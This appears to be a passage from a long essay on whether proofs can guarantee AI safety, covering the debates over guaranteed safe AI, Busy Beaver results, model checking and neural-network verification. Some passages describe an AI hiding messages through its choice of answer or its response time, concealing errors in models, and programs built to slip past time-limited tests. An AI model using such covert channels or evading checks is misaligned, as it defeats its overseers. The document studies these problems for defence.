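The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith make a separate argument for impossibility in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that nobody can build an AI equal to human intelligence, because engineers would first need a mathematical model that predicts how the human brain behaves. The brain is a complex system, by which they mean that its parts depend on one another, it constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, and it has no fixed set of possible states. They hold that mathematics can describe such systems only in part. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they compare the best a computer could do to a weather forecast, which partly emulates the weather.

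*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) bases the formal part of the argument on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if its average over a long time in one history equals its average over all possible histories. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5 per cent a round, so a £100 stake becomes £13,150 on average after 100 rounds. But a typical player, who wins 50 rounds and loses 50, ends up with about 52 pence.

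Machine learning has a related problem, because good results on past data support a prediction only if new data come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour keeps changing in ways that break this condition. They also argue that nobody can obtain the equations and starting state for a brain's roughly 10^26 interacting particles and their surroundings, though they do not deny that a computer could simulate a brain if it were given both.

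The mathematics of the gamble is proved, but the claim that adequate models will never exist is a judgement about the future of science. A non-ergodic process can still have exact bounds. After n rounds of the gamble, the £100 has become between 100 × 0.6^n and 100 × 1.5^n pounds. Landgrebe and Smith warn that this simple example does not generalise to real complex systems. Their case therefore depends on whether models of those systems are available, which non-ergodicity alone does not settle.

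Their argument is about building human-level AI, not analysing machines. They say in their book that even self-learning models behave deterministically once trained and deployed. The complex system is therefore the human and social world around the computer, so the argument is most relevant to proofs that need a model of that world. It casts doubt on any calculated probability that an AI adviser will harm an economy, because the calculation depends on how people will behave. It is much weaker against a proof that covers every input in a stated range, because such a proof holds however often each input occurs.

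Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry instead base their argument on the machine's physical parts, which wear out and affect their surroundings in many ways unrelated to the computation. A control system has to detect these effects, model them, compare them with a goal and correct them, but it can do this for only a tiny fraction of the physical signals around it. They are concerned with machinery that can maintain itself and make its own spare parts without people. They argue that side effects that help the parts survive and multiply would accumulate, as useful traits do in evolution, and would eventually make the planet unlivable for humans.

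A control system can work even though it tracks only some of its effects. A thermostat, for example, can keep a room between 18 and 22 degrees without tracking individual air molecules. Ellen and Landry agree that the crux is whether the possible control falls short of the necessary control. They think it must, but their argument is informal. Critics reply that a capable AI might correct harmful drift better than people can, and that the danger could be serious without being logically necessary. Ellen and Landry's argument also concerns self-sufficient machinery over decades or centuries, whereas people still make and replace the parts of today's data centres. The argument gives no reason to think that people cannot bound a particular physical effect of those machines.

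## The case that assurance will stay partial

Some engineers and safety researchers value formal methods but deny that proofs can give strong guarantees about what AI does in the world. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues this against Tegmark and Omohundro and against the guaranteed safe AI design of Dalrymple and colleagues. Dickson expects five limitations:

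1. Proofs are about symbols, so any guarantee about physical behaviour will at best concern a rough approximation of it, over a short time.
2. Most of the worst threats from AI are too complex to model.
3. Nobody can measure the starting state of the world in enough detail.
4. AI will not help much with the modelling until it is so advanced that the help comes too late.
5. Nobody can tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them without intensive, continuous inspection.

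Dickson illustrates the first limitation with the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a tool called PropCheck to prove that the lander's software would not fail from its own bugs. They did not prove that the landing would succeed, or even that the computer would not short-circuit. By the figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore cut the failure rate from about 50 per cent to about 40. Developers of self-driving cars also use formal verification, but no car comes with a proof that it will not crash. Such a proof would be worth a great deal of money, so Dickson takes its absence as a sign that it is not practical.

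Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but replies that an imperfect model can still support a true statement about safety. Whether it does depends on how well people can define harm, model the environment and measure its starting state. These are separate problems. People could model a city perfectly, for example, without having settled what counts as harm.

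### Writing down what counts as harm

Philosophers have tried many times to define harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) quotes a description of it as a "Frankensteinian jumble" and offers a formal definition based on causation, because machines lack the informal understanding that guides people. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham, 2025) reports that safety engineers have for decades worked to reduce physical harm to people, property and the environment, but that governments and researchers now want AI safety to include social harms as well. Some cases are unclear under any definition. Dickson asks whether a genuine photograph presented out of context counts as misinformation.

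Instead of measuring harm directly, engineers can measure something easier, such as the number of injuries that hospital patients report. But an AI that tries to minimise this number could do so by discouraging reports. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure which normally tracks harm well may stop doing so once a system optimises for it. They therefore require specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by optimising further.

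Ammann replies that engineers can specify what a system must avoid in one setting without defining everything people value. This works for the pressure tank, where nobody disputes the limit. Ammann concedes that it does not work for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal specification of safety.

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no specification of harm can ever be complete. Let O be whether an action is really harmful and S the specification's verdict on it. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain O is before anyone knows the verdict. The mutual information I(O; S) measures how much of that uncertainty the verdict removes. Young's theorem is that

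I(O; S) < H(O)

whenever people define harm outside the specification and its meaning is ambiguous or depends on context. The difference between the two sides is the uncertainty that remains once the verdict is known. Standard information theory shows only that this difference cannot be negative. To make it positive, Young has to assume that the specification leaves some cases open, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

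An incomplete specification can also be safe. Suppose half of a robot's possible actions are harmful, so that H(O) is 1 bit. One rule misjudges a tenth of the harmful actions and a tenth of the harmless ones, and captures 0.53 bits. A stricter rule captures only 0.31 bits, but it forbids every harmful action, along with half of the harmless ones. Young's proposed measure of alignment, the ratio of I(O; S) to H(O), would rank the more dangerous rule higher. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that the danger of an omission depends on the task, the environment and the actions available.

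Omissions matter more when an AI searches for the highest possible score. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a lower bound on how much information a scoring formula must contain about people's true values before it is safe to maximise. The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Human values have more structure, since someone who objects to losing one finger, for example, will also object to losing two.

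In a later paper, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) adds that even a simplified version of checking whether an AI has interpreted its rules consistently is NP-complete. No known method solves every problem of this kind quickly. But any such problem can be translated into a standard logic problem called satisfiability, and Tegmark and Omohundro note that chip designers routinely used satisfiability solvers by 2000. Many practical cases may therefore be manageable.

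Young concludes that physical limits should back up the software. A circuit breaker trips when the current is too high, whatever the software does, and hardware could limit a robot's speed, force and reach in the same way. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, supports the need for such limits, noting that filters on an AI's text do not check whether a movement is physically safe. A weak motor cannot crush anyone, so nobody has to define crushing in the software. But a robot with weak motors can still hand a patient the wrong medicine, and limits on force do not constrain a program that only writes text. Young describes the hardware framework as work in progress.

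### Modelling the environment

*Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) argues that a world model does not solve the safety problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, would rather list the threats directly and ask why each one would or would not be a problem.

The main example in this dispute is DNA synthesis. Machines that make DNA to order could help someone build a dangerous virus, and Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI tools would not produce biochemical designs unless these were "provably safe for humans". Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists cannot identify about 40 per cent of human RNA, and the proof would also need quantum chemistry. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus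 does to a person would mean simulating both for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Omohundro answered in a comment on Ammann's post that the proposal was much simpler. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine cannot make anything else. This avoids simulating the body, and comparing a sequence with a list is easy. But most of the objection still applies, because people would judge which sequences are safe and the proof would cover only the machine's restriction to the list. The board would have to account for buyers who join permitted fragments into a forbidden sequence, and researchers would have to wait for approval of every new sequence.

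Ammann suggests a way to judge new sequences without predicting the course of a disease. A virus has to enter a cell to infect it, so a checker could model whether each pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells would let the virus in. If a virus had 10 proteins and the cells had 3,000, there would be 30,000 pairs to model, each in a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. The check would reject some useful gene therapies, but that is acceptable if it never passes a dangerous virus.

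This is an over-approximation, a model that allows everything that can happen and perhaps more. It makes the task much smaller, but Ammann admits that the full plan is beyond current capabilities. The model of each pair would also have to be sound, since one missed interaction could let a virus through. The check covers only viral infection, while Dickson also mentions harmful DNA that someone inserts into a cell with gene-editing tools.

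Over-approximation can make useful proofs impossible if the model allows too much. If a model allows pedestrians to step off the kerb at any moment, it is impossible to prove that a car driving past them will never hit anyone. If the model assumes that pedestrians wait for a green light, the proof may succeed, but it does not cover those who cross on red. Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that sound models can be tight enough to be useful. That is too sweeping, since the tank has such a model, but nobody has shown one for a city street.

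Ammann also cites a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, and adding three springs to the model made it accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. The example shows that a model can leave out a great deal of physics and still work well. However, nobody has proved a limit on the error of those springs, so the example doesn't show that a simplified model can support a guarantee.

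Another reply is to include the uncertainty in the model and prove a limit on the probability of failure. Dickson thinks this gives up what made the idea attractive, because a machine that makes a dangerous pathogen 1 per cent of the time is unacceptable. Ammann answers that a proved upper limit is more than an estimate, even though it is relative to the model. But the limit has to be low enough for the use. A limit of 1 per cent could be acceptable for the chance that a warehouse gets too warm, but a limit of 1 per cent per order would allow an average of ten dangerous sequences in every thousand orders.

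Human readers are especially hard to model, because a capable AI might hide a message or manipulate people through its choice of answer. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give it or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. With 1,000 acceptable answers, its choice could convey about 10 bits. The proof requirement would suit some mathematical and engineering problems but would be far too restrictive for an AI that gives advice. A commenter on the post added that the AI's response time could carry a message.

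### Measuring the starting state

Even a perfect model needs data about the present. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that physics alone cannot show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. Dickson objects that collecting such data is often the hardest and most expensive part of modelling. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would require about 1.4 million petabytes.

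In a chaotic system, much better measurements extend predictions only a little. A double pendulum has a second rod hanging from the end of the first, with a weight at the end of each. Suppose that any error in its measured position doubles every second. An error of one millionth of the pendulum's length grows to the full length in about 20 seconds, because 2^20 is about a million, and the prediction is then useless. A measurement a thousand times as accurate extends the prediction by only about 10 seconds, because 2^10 is about a thousand. Predicting the position of a two-metre pendulum a minute ahead would require measuring it to within about a thousandth of the width of a proton.

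Ammann replies that only precise predictions need such precise data. The pendulum shows how this can be true, because we can work out a limit on how high its outer weight swings without predicting its path. Suppose the rods are very light and one metre long, the weights are equal, and someone lets go of the pendulum when both rods are horizontal. Both weights start level with the pivot, so their heights above it add up to zero. The pendulum cannot gain energy, so this sum can never rise above zero. The outer weight is never more than a metre above the inner one. If the outer weight's height is h, the inner weight's height is therefore at least h − 1, and the two heights add up to at least 2h − 1. Since this cannot be more than zero, the outer weight never rises more than half a metre above the pivot.

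This limit holds forever, although nobody can predict where the weight will be in a minute. If both weights started a centimetre higher than measured, the limit would rise by only a centimetre. The proof works because energy gives a simple limit on all the possible motions. Nobody knows a comparable law for a crowd or an economy. Without one, a sound model can track the range of possible positions, but that range doubles every second and soon covers every possible position.

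Repeated measurement can keep the range small. Ammann describes a design in which an advanced controller stays in charge only while a verifier can show, at least two steps ahead, that a simple backup could still return the system to safety. Guarantees may cover only short periods, as Dickson points out, but under this design short periods are enough for systems that can shut down safely, such as a chemical plant. The design does not help when the harm can't be reversed, such as after a virus has escaped or someone has published a secret.

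Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI is dangerous because it can carry out complicated plans reliably, the world must be predictable enough for people to build accurate models of it too. But a proof of safety has to cover every plan the model allows, while an attacker needs only one that works and can correct it along the way.

### Help from AI and the match between proof and machine

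Dickson expects AI to help with proofs but doubts that it will soon transform modelling. Experts have already spent millions of hours on the relevant physics, biology and brain scanning, and Dickson does not think adding many more workers of the same ability would make enough difference. The number of hours is a weak reason for doubt, because ten thousand copies of an AI could work a million hours in just over four days. A stronger reason is that experiments and brain scans take laboratory time, however many workers are available to analyse the results.

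AI has become much better at proving theorems since Dickson wrote, but Dickson never considered proof the hardest step. Ammann expects AI to draft models too, and to look for surprising consequences that reveal mistakes in them. But an AI with bad aims could hide an error in a model, so how fast people can check the models would limit how much AI can help.

Dickson's last limitation is that a valid proof may not describe the machine actually in use. A buyer with a valid proof about a DNA synthesiser still needs to know that their device has the same circuits as the one in the proof, with no defects or hidden access. People who use a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the machine at all. Ammann replies that cryptographic methods can tie a proof to a particular system, but concedes that this works only if nobody has tampered with the hardware.

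### Narrow guarantees and general AI

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that large AI models have far too many weights for formal verification. Ammann largely agrees, and so does Omohundro about the networks behind today's language models. Both would instead check what the AI proposes before it can affect the world.

Omohundro thinks an AI that receives formal problems and returns solutions with proofs could solve any problem people want solved. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that people would stop there. A user could turn such a tool into an agent with a simple loop that asks for a robot's best next action, carries it out and asks again. Omohundro acknowledges the risk and adds that models small enough to run on a phone may soon be able to cause harm. He thinks the answer is to protect the infrastructure they could attack, but this would protect only the systems that people manage to secure.

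In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates discuss narrow, well-understood tasks when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but powerful general AI when they argue that guarantees are necessary. Hatfield-Dodds also called it pointless to monitor a system that has a guarantee, but monitoring is useful when the guarantee depends on a model, because the model can fail. The complaint about narrow tasks is harder to answer, because Ammann recommends the approach for power grids and supply chains and says it is less suitable where the outcome depends on what individual people do.

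Ammann answers that many narrow applications could together provide broad coverage, and that secure software and infrastructure would limit the damage any AI could do. Dickson also expects formal verification to make cars and drones safer and to prevent software failures in power plants and water systems, but not to prove that a car will not crash. Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the guaranteed safe AI paper was drafted, wants to see a working demonstration before accepting any larger claim.

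## Does a finite machine make every question answerable?

Turing's theorem is about machines with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with a finite number of states must eventually halt or return to an earlier state, so in principle anyone can learn what it does by waiting, but the wait may be impossibly long. Answering a decidable question is feasible only if an algorithm can do it with the time and memory people have. Nobody knows how to answer some questions about even very small machines.

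### Machines with five states

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer. It has an endless tape divided into cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and a head that reads one cell at a time. What the machine does next depends only on its current state and the digit under the head. For example, this table describes a machine with three states:

| State | Head reads 0 | Head reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
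| A | Write 1, move left, go to B | Write 1, move right, stay in A |
| B | Write 1, move right, go to C | Write 1, move left, stay in B |
| C | Halt | Write 1, move right, go to A |

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó posed the Busy Beaver problem, which is to find S(n), the largest number of steps that a machine with n states can take before it halts, if it starts on a tape of zeros. No algorithm can compute S(n) for every n, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem for machines that start on a tape of zeros, which is also undecidable. A machine with n states that is still running after S(n) steps will never halt, so running it for that long would settle whether it halts.

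Mathematicians can still work out particular values. S(1) is 1, S(2) is 6, S(3) is 21 and S(4) is 107. In 1963 Radó thought the four-state case looked "entirely hopeless". Allen Brady later solved it, but in 1990 he predicted that nobody would ever prove the value for five.

*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved that S(5) is 47,176,870. In 1989, two researchers found a machine that halts after exactly this many steps, and a modern computer can easily simulate it. The hard part was showing that every five-state machine that runs longer never halts.

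A table for five states has ten entries. Each entry can contain any of 20 instructions or a halt, so there are 21^10 tables, or about 16.7 trillion. The collaboration's program avoids running most of them. It starts with an empty table, runs the machine until it reaches a missing entry, and makes a copy of the table for each way of filling that entry. If the first entry is "write 0, move right, stay in A", the machine moves right forever and never uses the other nine, so one proof covers all 794 billion ways of filling them. The program also skips machines that differ only in the names of their states, and many mirror images. That left 181,385,789 machines.

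Each of these machines then went through a series of programs called deciders, which return "halts", "does not halt" or "unknown". A decider that looks for loops settled 175,373,810 machines, almost 97 per cent. It detects machines that return to an earlier arrangement of the tape or repeat the same pattern while moving steadily along it.

The three-state machine in the table above would escape this decider. It sweeps back and forth over a block of 1s and adds a 1 at each end, so every sweep is longer than the one before. But it is possible to prove that it never halts without following it forever. A configuration is the machine's state together with the contents of the tape and the position of the head. The proof needs a set of configurations that includes the starting one, includes no halting one, and is closed, which means that a step from any configuration in the set leads to another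 in the set. Here, the set contains every configuration in which the 1s on the tape form a single unbroken block and one of these is true:

- The state is A, and the head is on the block or just to the right of it. The block may be empty.
- The state is B, and the head is on the block or just to the left of it.
- The state is C, and the head is on the block.

The machine halts only if it reads a 0 in state C, which never happens in this set. The other five entries in the table all lead from one configuration in the set to another. For example, if the machine is in state B just to the left of the block, it writes a 1 that joins the block, moves right onto the block's old first digit and enters state C. Five short checks therefore prove that the machine never halts. The set also includes some configurations that the machine never reaches, but they don't affect the proof because none of them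 halts.

Most of the deciders search for closed sets like this one automatically. One decider, which builds them from short runs of neighbouring digits, settled about six million machines. Thirteen machines remained and needed individual proofs. One of these enters a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps. A computer simulating 10^18 steps a second would take more than 10^26 years to get that far, so simulation alone could never have settled every machine.

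The collaboration wrote the enumeration and the deciders in Coq, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. Coq first checks a proof that the deciders never return a wrong verdict, then runs them on all the machines. This takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. People who want to be sure of the result have to trust Coq and read the 121-line file containing the theorem and its definitions, but not the other 27,000 lines or so. According to BusyBeaverWiki's newsletter *TMBR* (2026), contributors completed a translation into Lean, a similar program, in July 2026, and made most of it with the AI model Claude.

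The proof shows only whether each machine halts when its tape starts empty, while exhaustive analysis would have to cover every starting tape. Blanchard and colleagues leave open whether some five-state machine is universal, meaning it could carry out any computation given a suitable program on its tape. If such a machine exists, no algorithm can predict for every starting tape whether it will halt.

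### Machines with six states

There are about 33 billion six-state machines to examine after the same kind of reduction. On 30 October 2026, 608 were unresolved, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, counting machines known to share the same answer as one. There were 1,303 when counted individually. The grouped count was 1,326 at the end of 2025, according to BusyBeaverWiki's list of unresolved machines. The September issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* attributes much of that month's faster progress to AI solvers.

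A few of the remaining machines may be much harder than the rest. One of them, called Antihydra, computes a sequence of numbers that starts at 8. If a number is even, the next one is 3/2 times as large. If it is odd, the machine subtracts 1 before multiplying by 3/2. The sequence begins

8, 12, 18, 27, 39, 57, 84, 126, 189, 282.

Antihydra halts if, at any point, there have been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. We can track this with a score that goes up by 2 for every even number and down by 1 for every odd number, so the machine halts if the score falls below zero.

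If odd and even numbers came up at random with equal probability, the score would rise by half a point per number on average. The chance of it ever falling one point below its current value would be about 0.618, and the chance of it falling k points below would be 0.618^k. With the score at about 1.07 billion, Blanchard and colleagues estimate on this basis that the chance of Antihydra ever halting is less than one in 10^224,000,000. This is not a proof, because the numbers come from a fixed rule rather than at random. Nobody has proved that Antihydra never halts, and its rule resembles the one in the Collatz conjecture, which is notoriously hard.

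Other six-state machines halt, but only after an extraordinarily long time. The longest run known so far takes more steps than the value of a tower of exponents, 2^(2^(2^…)), in which the number of twos is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) describes these numbers as physically impossible to write out in standard notation. To show that such machines halt, researchers had to prove rules that let them skip enormous numbers of steps at once.

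With more states, a machine can encode famous problems exactly. Programmers have built a 25-state machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. The conjecture, which dates from 1742 and is still open, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In September 2026, a mathematician described a 120-state machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is false. Two months later, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that a human proof of the hypothesis had emerged while mathematicians were checking an AI's proof. A correct proof of the hypothesis also proves that this machine never halts. A question about one small machine can therefore stay open for a long time and still be answered eventually.

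Proofs about some machines need stronger assumptions. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 748-state machine that works like the program that searches for a proof of 1 = 0. It halts only if it finds a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory, so mathematicians would need further axioms to determine S(748).

### What finite memory changes

All these machines have an endless tape. Suppose instead that a computer with 80 gigabytes of memory applies Antihydra's rule. The number grows by half each time, adding about 0.585 bits, so it fills the memory after about 1.1 trillion applications. A long enough run will show whether the score falls below zero before then, so that question is decidable. The answer would not settle the conjecture, which is about the whole endless sequence.

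A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states. If it receives no input, each state determines the next, so once the machine returns to an earlier state, it repeats the same cycle forever. It must either halt or return to an earlier state within 2^m steps. Running it for 2^m steps therefore shows whether it will ever do a given thing.

When a machine takes inputs, a state can have several possible successors. An analyst can start from the initial state, list every state that some input leads to, do the same for each of those, and continue until no new states appear. This method covers input sequences of any length, because past inputs affect the machine's future only through its current state. The analyst can also treat random numbers from outside the machine as inputs. Turing's and Rice's theorems therefore do not prevent a complete analysis of a computer with a fixed memory, provided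 the analyst counts as memory any storage the computer can write to, including disks and other people's servers.

The number of states is the obstacle. With 300 bits, enough to store about 38 letters, a machine already has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. An 80-gigabyte memory, the size found on some of the graphics processors that run AI models, holds 6.4 × 10^11 bits. It therefore has

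2^(6.4 × 10^11) ≈ 10^(1.9 × 10^11)

states, a number with more than 190 billion digits. A running machine may reach only a tiny fraction of these. If 70 of the 80 gigabytes hold a network's weights, which stay the same while it runs, only the other ten can change. But those ten gigabytes still have about 10^(2.4 × 10^10) states.

### Model checking

Engineers analyse finite machines by model checking. They give a program, the model checker, a description of a system and specify a property the system should have. For example, traffic lights at a crossroads should never show green in both directions. The checker explores the states that the system can reach. If it finds one that violates the property, it returns the steps that led there. If it explores every reachable state without finding a violation, the property holds for every possible run.

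Simple model checkers list the states one at a time, which works only for fairly small systems. Symbolic model checkers use formulas that each describe a whole set of states. Suppose a memory of 64 bits starts with every bit off, and at each step an outside input determines which two bits flip. We want to know whether exactly one bit can ever be on. The system can reach 2^63 states, and listing them at a billion a second would take 292 years.

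A symbolic checker starts with a formula for the initial state and works out which states are reachable in at most one step, then in at most two, and so on. After at most one step, the system can have zero or two bits on, and after at most two, it can have zero, two or four. After 32 rounds, the formula covers every pattern with an even number of bits on. The next round adds nothing new, so the checker has found every reachable state. One is odd, so the system can never have exactly one bit on.

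The final formula is short even though it describes 9.2 × 10^18 states. A common way to store such a formula is a decision diagram, which resembles a flow chart that checks one bit at a time. For this set of states, the diagram only has to track whether an even or odd number of the bits checked so far are on, so it needs two boxes for most bits and fewer than 130 in total.

But most sets of states have no short description. The plainest description of a set is a list with one binary digit for each state, 1 if the state is in the set and 0 if it is not. For a machine with m bits, this list has 2^m digits, so there are 2^(2^m) different sets. Each set needs its own description, and there are so few shorter strings of digits that fewer than one set in a thousand can have a description at least 11 digits shorter than the list. Symbolic methods work because engineers build systems with regular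 patterns that a formula can capture, but some useful circuits lack the right kind of pattern. Multipliers like the one Dijkstra considered are a well-known hard case, because the decision diagrams for the middle digits of a product grow exponentially with the length of the numbers.

### A program that does the opposite of its verdict

A cleverer checker might find a shortcut that today's methods miss. Tomás Pérez-Acle's *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* proves that no checker can have a shortcut for every program. In the simplest case, a checker reads a program's code and must determine whether the program will carry out a forbidden operation within T steps. This is decidable, because the checker can run the program for T steps and see. To show that nothing much faster is always right, the proof constructs a program that does the following:

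1. It runs the checker on its own code, with the same limit of T steps.
2. If the verdict is "permitted", it carries out the forbidden operation. If the verdict is "forbidden", it does nothing.

If the verdict comes early enough for the program to act on it within the limit, the verdict is wrong, as in Panigrahy and Sharan's result about time limits. A checker that is always right must therefore spend about T steps on this program, apart from the overhead of running one program inside another. Pérez-Acle also shows that the program can be short. It has to contain the checker's code and the number T, which takes few digits to write. Doubling the limit makes the program only about one bit longer but doubles the time the checker needs.

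Pérez-Acle ran the construction against eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. One checker simulated the program for the full time and was right at every limit. Another simulated it for half the time. At the 1,024-step limit, this checker gave its verdict after 513 steps, and the program carried out the forbidden operation at step 515. The others included one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction and one that tossed a coin. Each of the seven faster checkers was wrong at every limit about the program written against it.

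Checking also requires a minimum amount of memory. Suppose a checker is always right about whether programs that use at most m bits of memory will ever carry out the forbidden operation. If the checker needed much less than m bits, a program could run the checker within its own m bits and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted. An always-correct checker therefore needs roughly as much memory as the largest programs it judges. This requirement is fairly mild, since someone who can afford a computer to run a program can usually afford another to check it.

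The result about time is more worrying, but narrower than it may seem. A machine with m bits can take up to 2^m steps before it repeats itself, so Pérez-Acle sets T to 2^m and concludes that finite does not mean feasible. But the program that forces the checker to take about 2^m steps has to run the checker, which may require far more than m bits of memory. The theorem therefore does not prove that checking a program that fits in m bits takes 2^m steps. Whether every problem that a computer can solve with little memory also has a fast solution is an old question in complexity theory. The known methods take exponential time in the worst case, so Pérez-Acle's conclusion is still reasonable in practice.

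### Accepting only some of the safe programs

A checker can avoid the trap by returning "unknown" when it has no proof. Pérez-Acle describes what it can then achieve in terms of three sets. O contains the programs that the checker is obliged to accept, A contains those it does accept, and P contains all the safe ones. The checker does its job if

O ⊆ A ⊆ P,

which means that it accepts everything in O and nothing unsafe. A checker that always reaches a verdict can do this exactly when some decidable set lies between O and P. P itself does not have to be decidable. For example, if users only need programs that load a number and return it, the checker can recognise these by their two instructions and reject everything else.

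Every such checker fails to certify some safe programs, and the proof constructs one. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and carries out the forbidden operation if it finds one. A sound checker can never certify this program, so the search never succeeds and the program is safe. The program is only slightly longer than the checker, by less than 950 characters in each of Pérez-Acle's tests with four simple checkers. Nobody is likely to need a program like this, so rejecting it does no practical harm.

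Rejecting ordinary programs is a bigger drawback. A very simple rule accepts a program only if the forbidden instruction appears nowhere in it, so it also rejects programs that contain the instruction but never reach it. Pérez-Acle tried this rule on every possible machine of a simple kind with three, four or five states. It accepted 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. These machines are small enough to classify exactly, so the wrong rejections come from the crude rule and not from any limit on computation. More careful methods did much better on another set, all 483,641 programs with up to four instructions from a small language. They certified 98.2 per cent of these programs for safety and made no mistakes.

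### Random programs and selected programs

Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions to find out how often ordinary programs cause trouble. Only 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and most of these carried out the forbidden operation within a few steps. Running each program for a fixed number of steps therefore caught nearly all of them. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, this test missed 30.2 per cent at 8 steps, 2.9 per cent at 16 steps and 0.2 per cent at 32 steps. At 64 steps it missed only two programs in the whole sample, and at 128 steps or more it missed none.

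These figures leave out programs whose behaviour the study could not establish. Some of those programs could misbehave only after an extremely long time, so the real number of missed violations may not be zero. The random programs also used no constant larger than 7. The easiest way to delay an action is to count down from some number d, which in this language puts the action at step 2d + 3, or step 17 at the latest. Longer delays need several parts of a program to work together, which seldom happens by chance.

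Longer tests did not remove every kind of error. Pérez-Acle also tested whether programs kept a secret, which meant publishing the same sequence of numbers whichever of two values the secret had. The test compared what the program had published in each case when time ran out. It wrongly rejected up to 0.37 per cent of the programs that kept the secret, and this rate did not fall as the test grew longer. The 5,434 programs it wrongly rejected at 4,096 steps all published the same endless sequence in both cases, but at different speeds. Wherever the test stopped, the program had published more of the sequence in one case than in the other. A proof that the full sequences match would clear such a program.

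The five-state Busy Beaver machines have a similar distribution, and their count is complete. The loop decider identified all but 183 of the 48,379,894 halting machines by simulating them for a limited time. A short test would therefore almost certainly be enough for a halting machine picked at random. It would not be enough to solve the Busy Beaver problem, which is to find the longest run among the machines that halt, because that run takes more than 47 million steps.

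People do not choose programs at random either. An attacker can write a countdown from a billion in a few instructions, and the program will pass any test of less than two billion steps. The attacker only needs to know roughly how long the test lasts. A checker that reads the code could recognise a simple countdown, so the attacker would have to hide the forbidden operation better, for example by making it depend on a hard mathematical problem. In one of Pérez-Acle's experiments, a program looked for an even number that is not the sum of two primes and would carry out the forbidden operation if it found one. The program passed tests of up to a million steps, and nobody can certify it as safe without proving Goldbach's conjecture.

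Optimisation can have the same effect without an attacker. Suppose one candidate program in a million breaks a rule in a way that the tests miss, and scores higher because of it. A single random candidate almost certainly does not have this fault. But if a search tries a million independent candidates, at least one will have the fault with a probability of 63 per cent, and the search will tend to keep that one because of its higher score. Training a neural network is also a search for high scores, although it adjusts one set of weights step by step instead of drawing programs at random. The rate of faults in random programs is therefore a poor guide to the rate in a trained system, especially if developers used the same tests to choose which version to keep.

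## How large a neural network can be verified?

An ordinary neural network always halts, so the difficulty in verifying one is the number of possible inputs. The precondition usually limits the inputs to a region, and a verifier must either prove that every input in the region gives an acceptable output or find one that does not. For example, the region might contain every picture that differs from a given photograph of a dog by at most two brightness steps out of 255 in each colour of each pixel, and an output might be acceptable if it gives "dog" the highest score.

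For a network of ReLU units, this question is decidable in exact arithmetic. Each unit is either active and passes its input on unchanged, or inactive and returns zero. For any given combination of active and inactive units, the network is a linear function, which is easy to check over a region with flat sides. But there may be far too many combinations to check them all.

### Turning a logic formula into a network

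Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that finding a violation in a ReLU network is NP-complete. The argument shows how to turn any problem in 3-SAT, a standard form of the satisfiability problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as

(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c),

and the problem is to find out whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause.

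Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not a" becomes 1 − a. The first clause then becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c),

which is 1 if at least one of the three values is 1, and 0 if all of them are 0. The second clause becomes 1 − ReLU(a + b − c − 1), which is 0 only if a and b are true and c is false. The network adds up these values, so an output of 2 means that the inputs satisfy both clauses.

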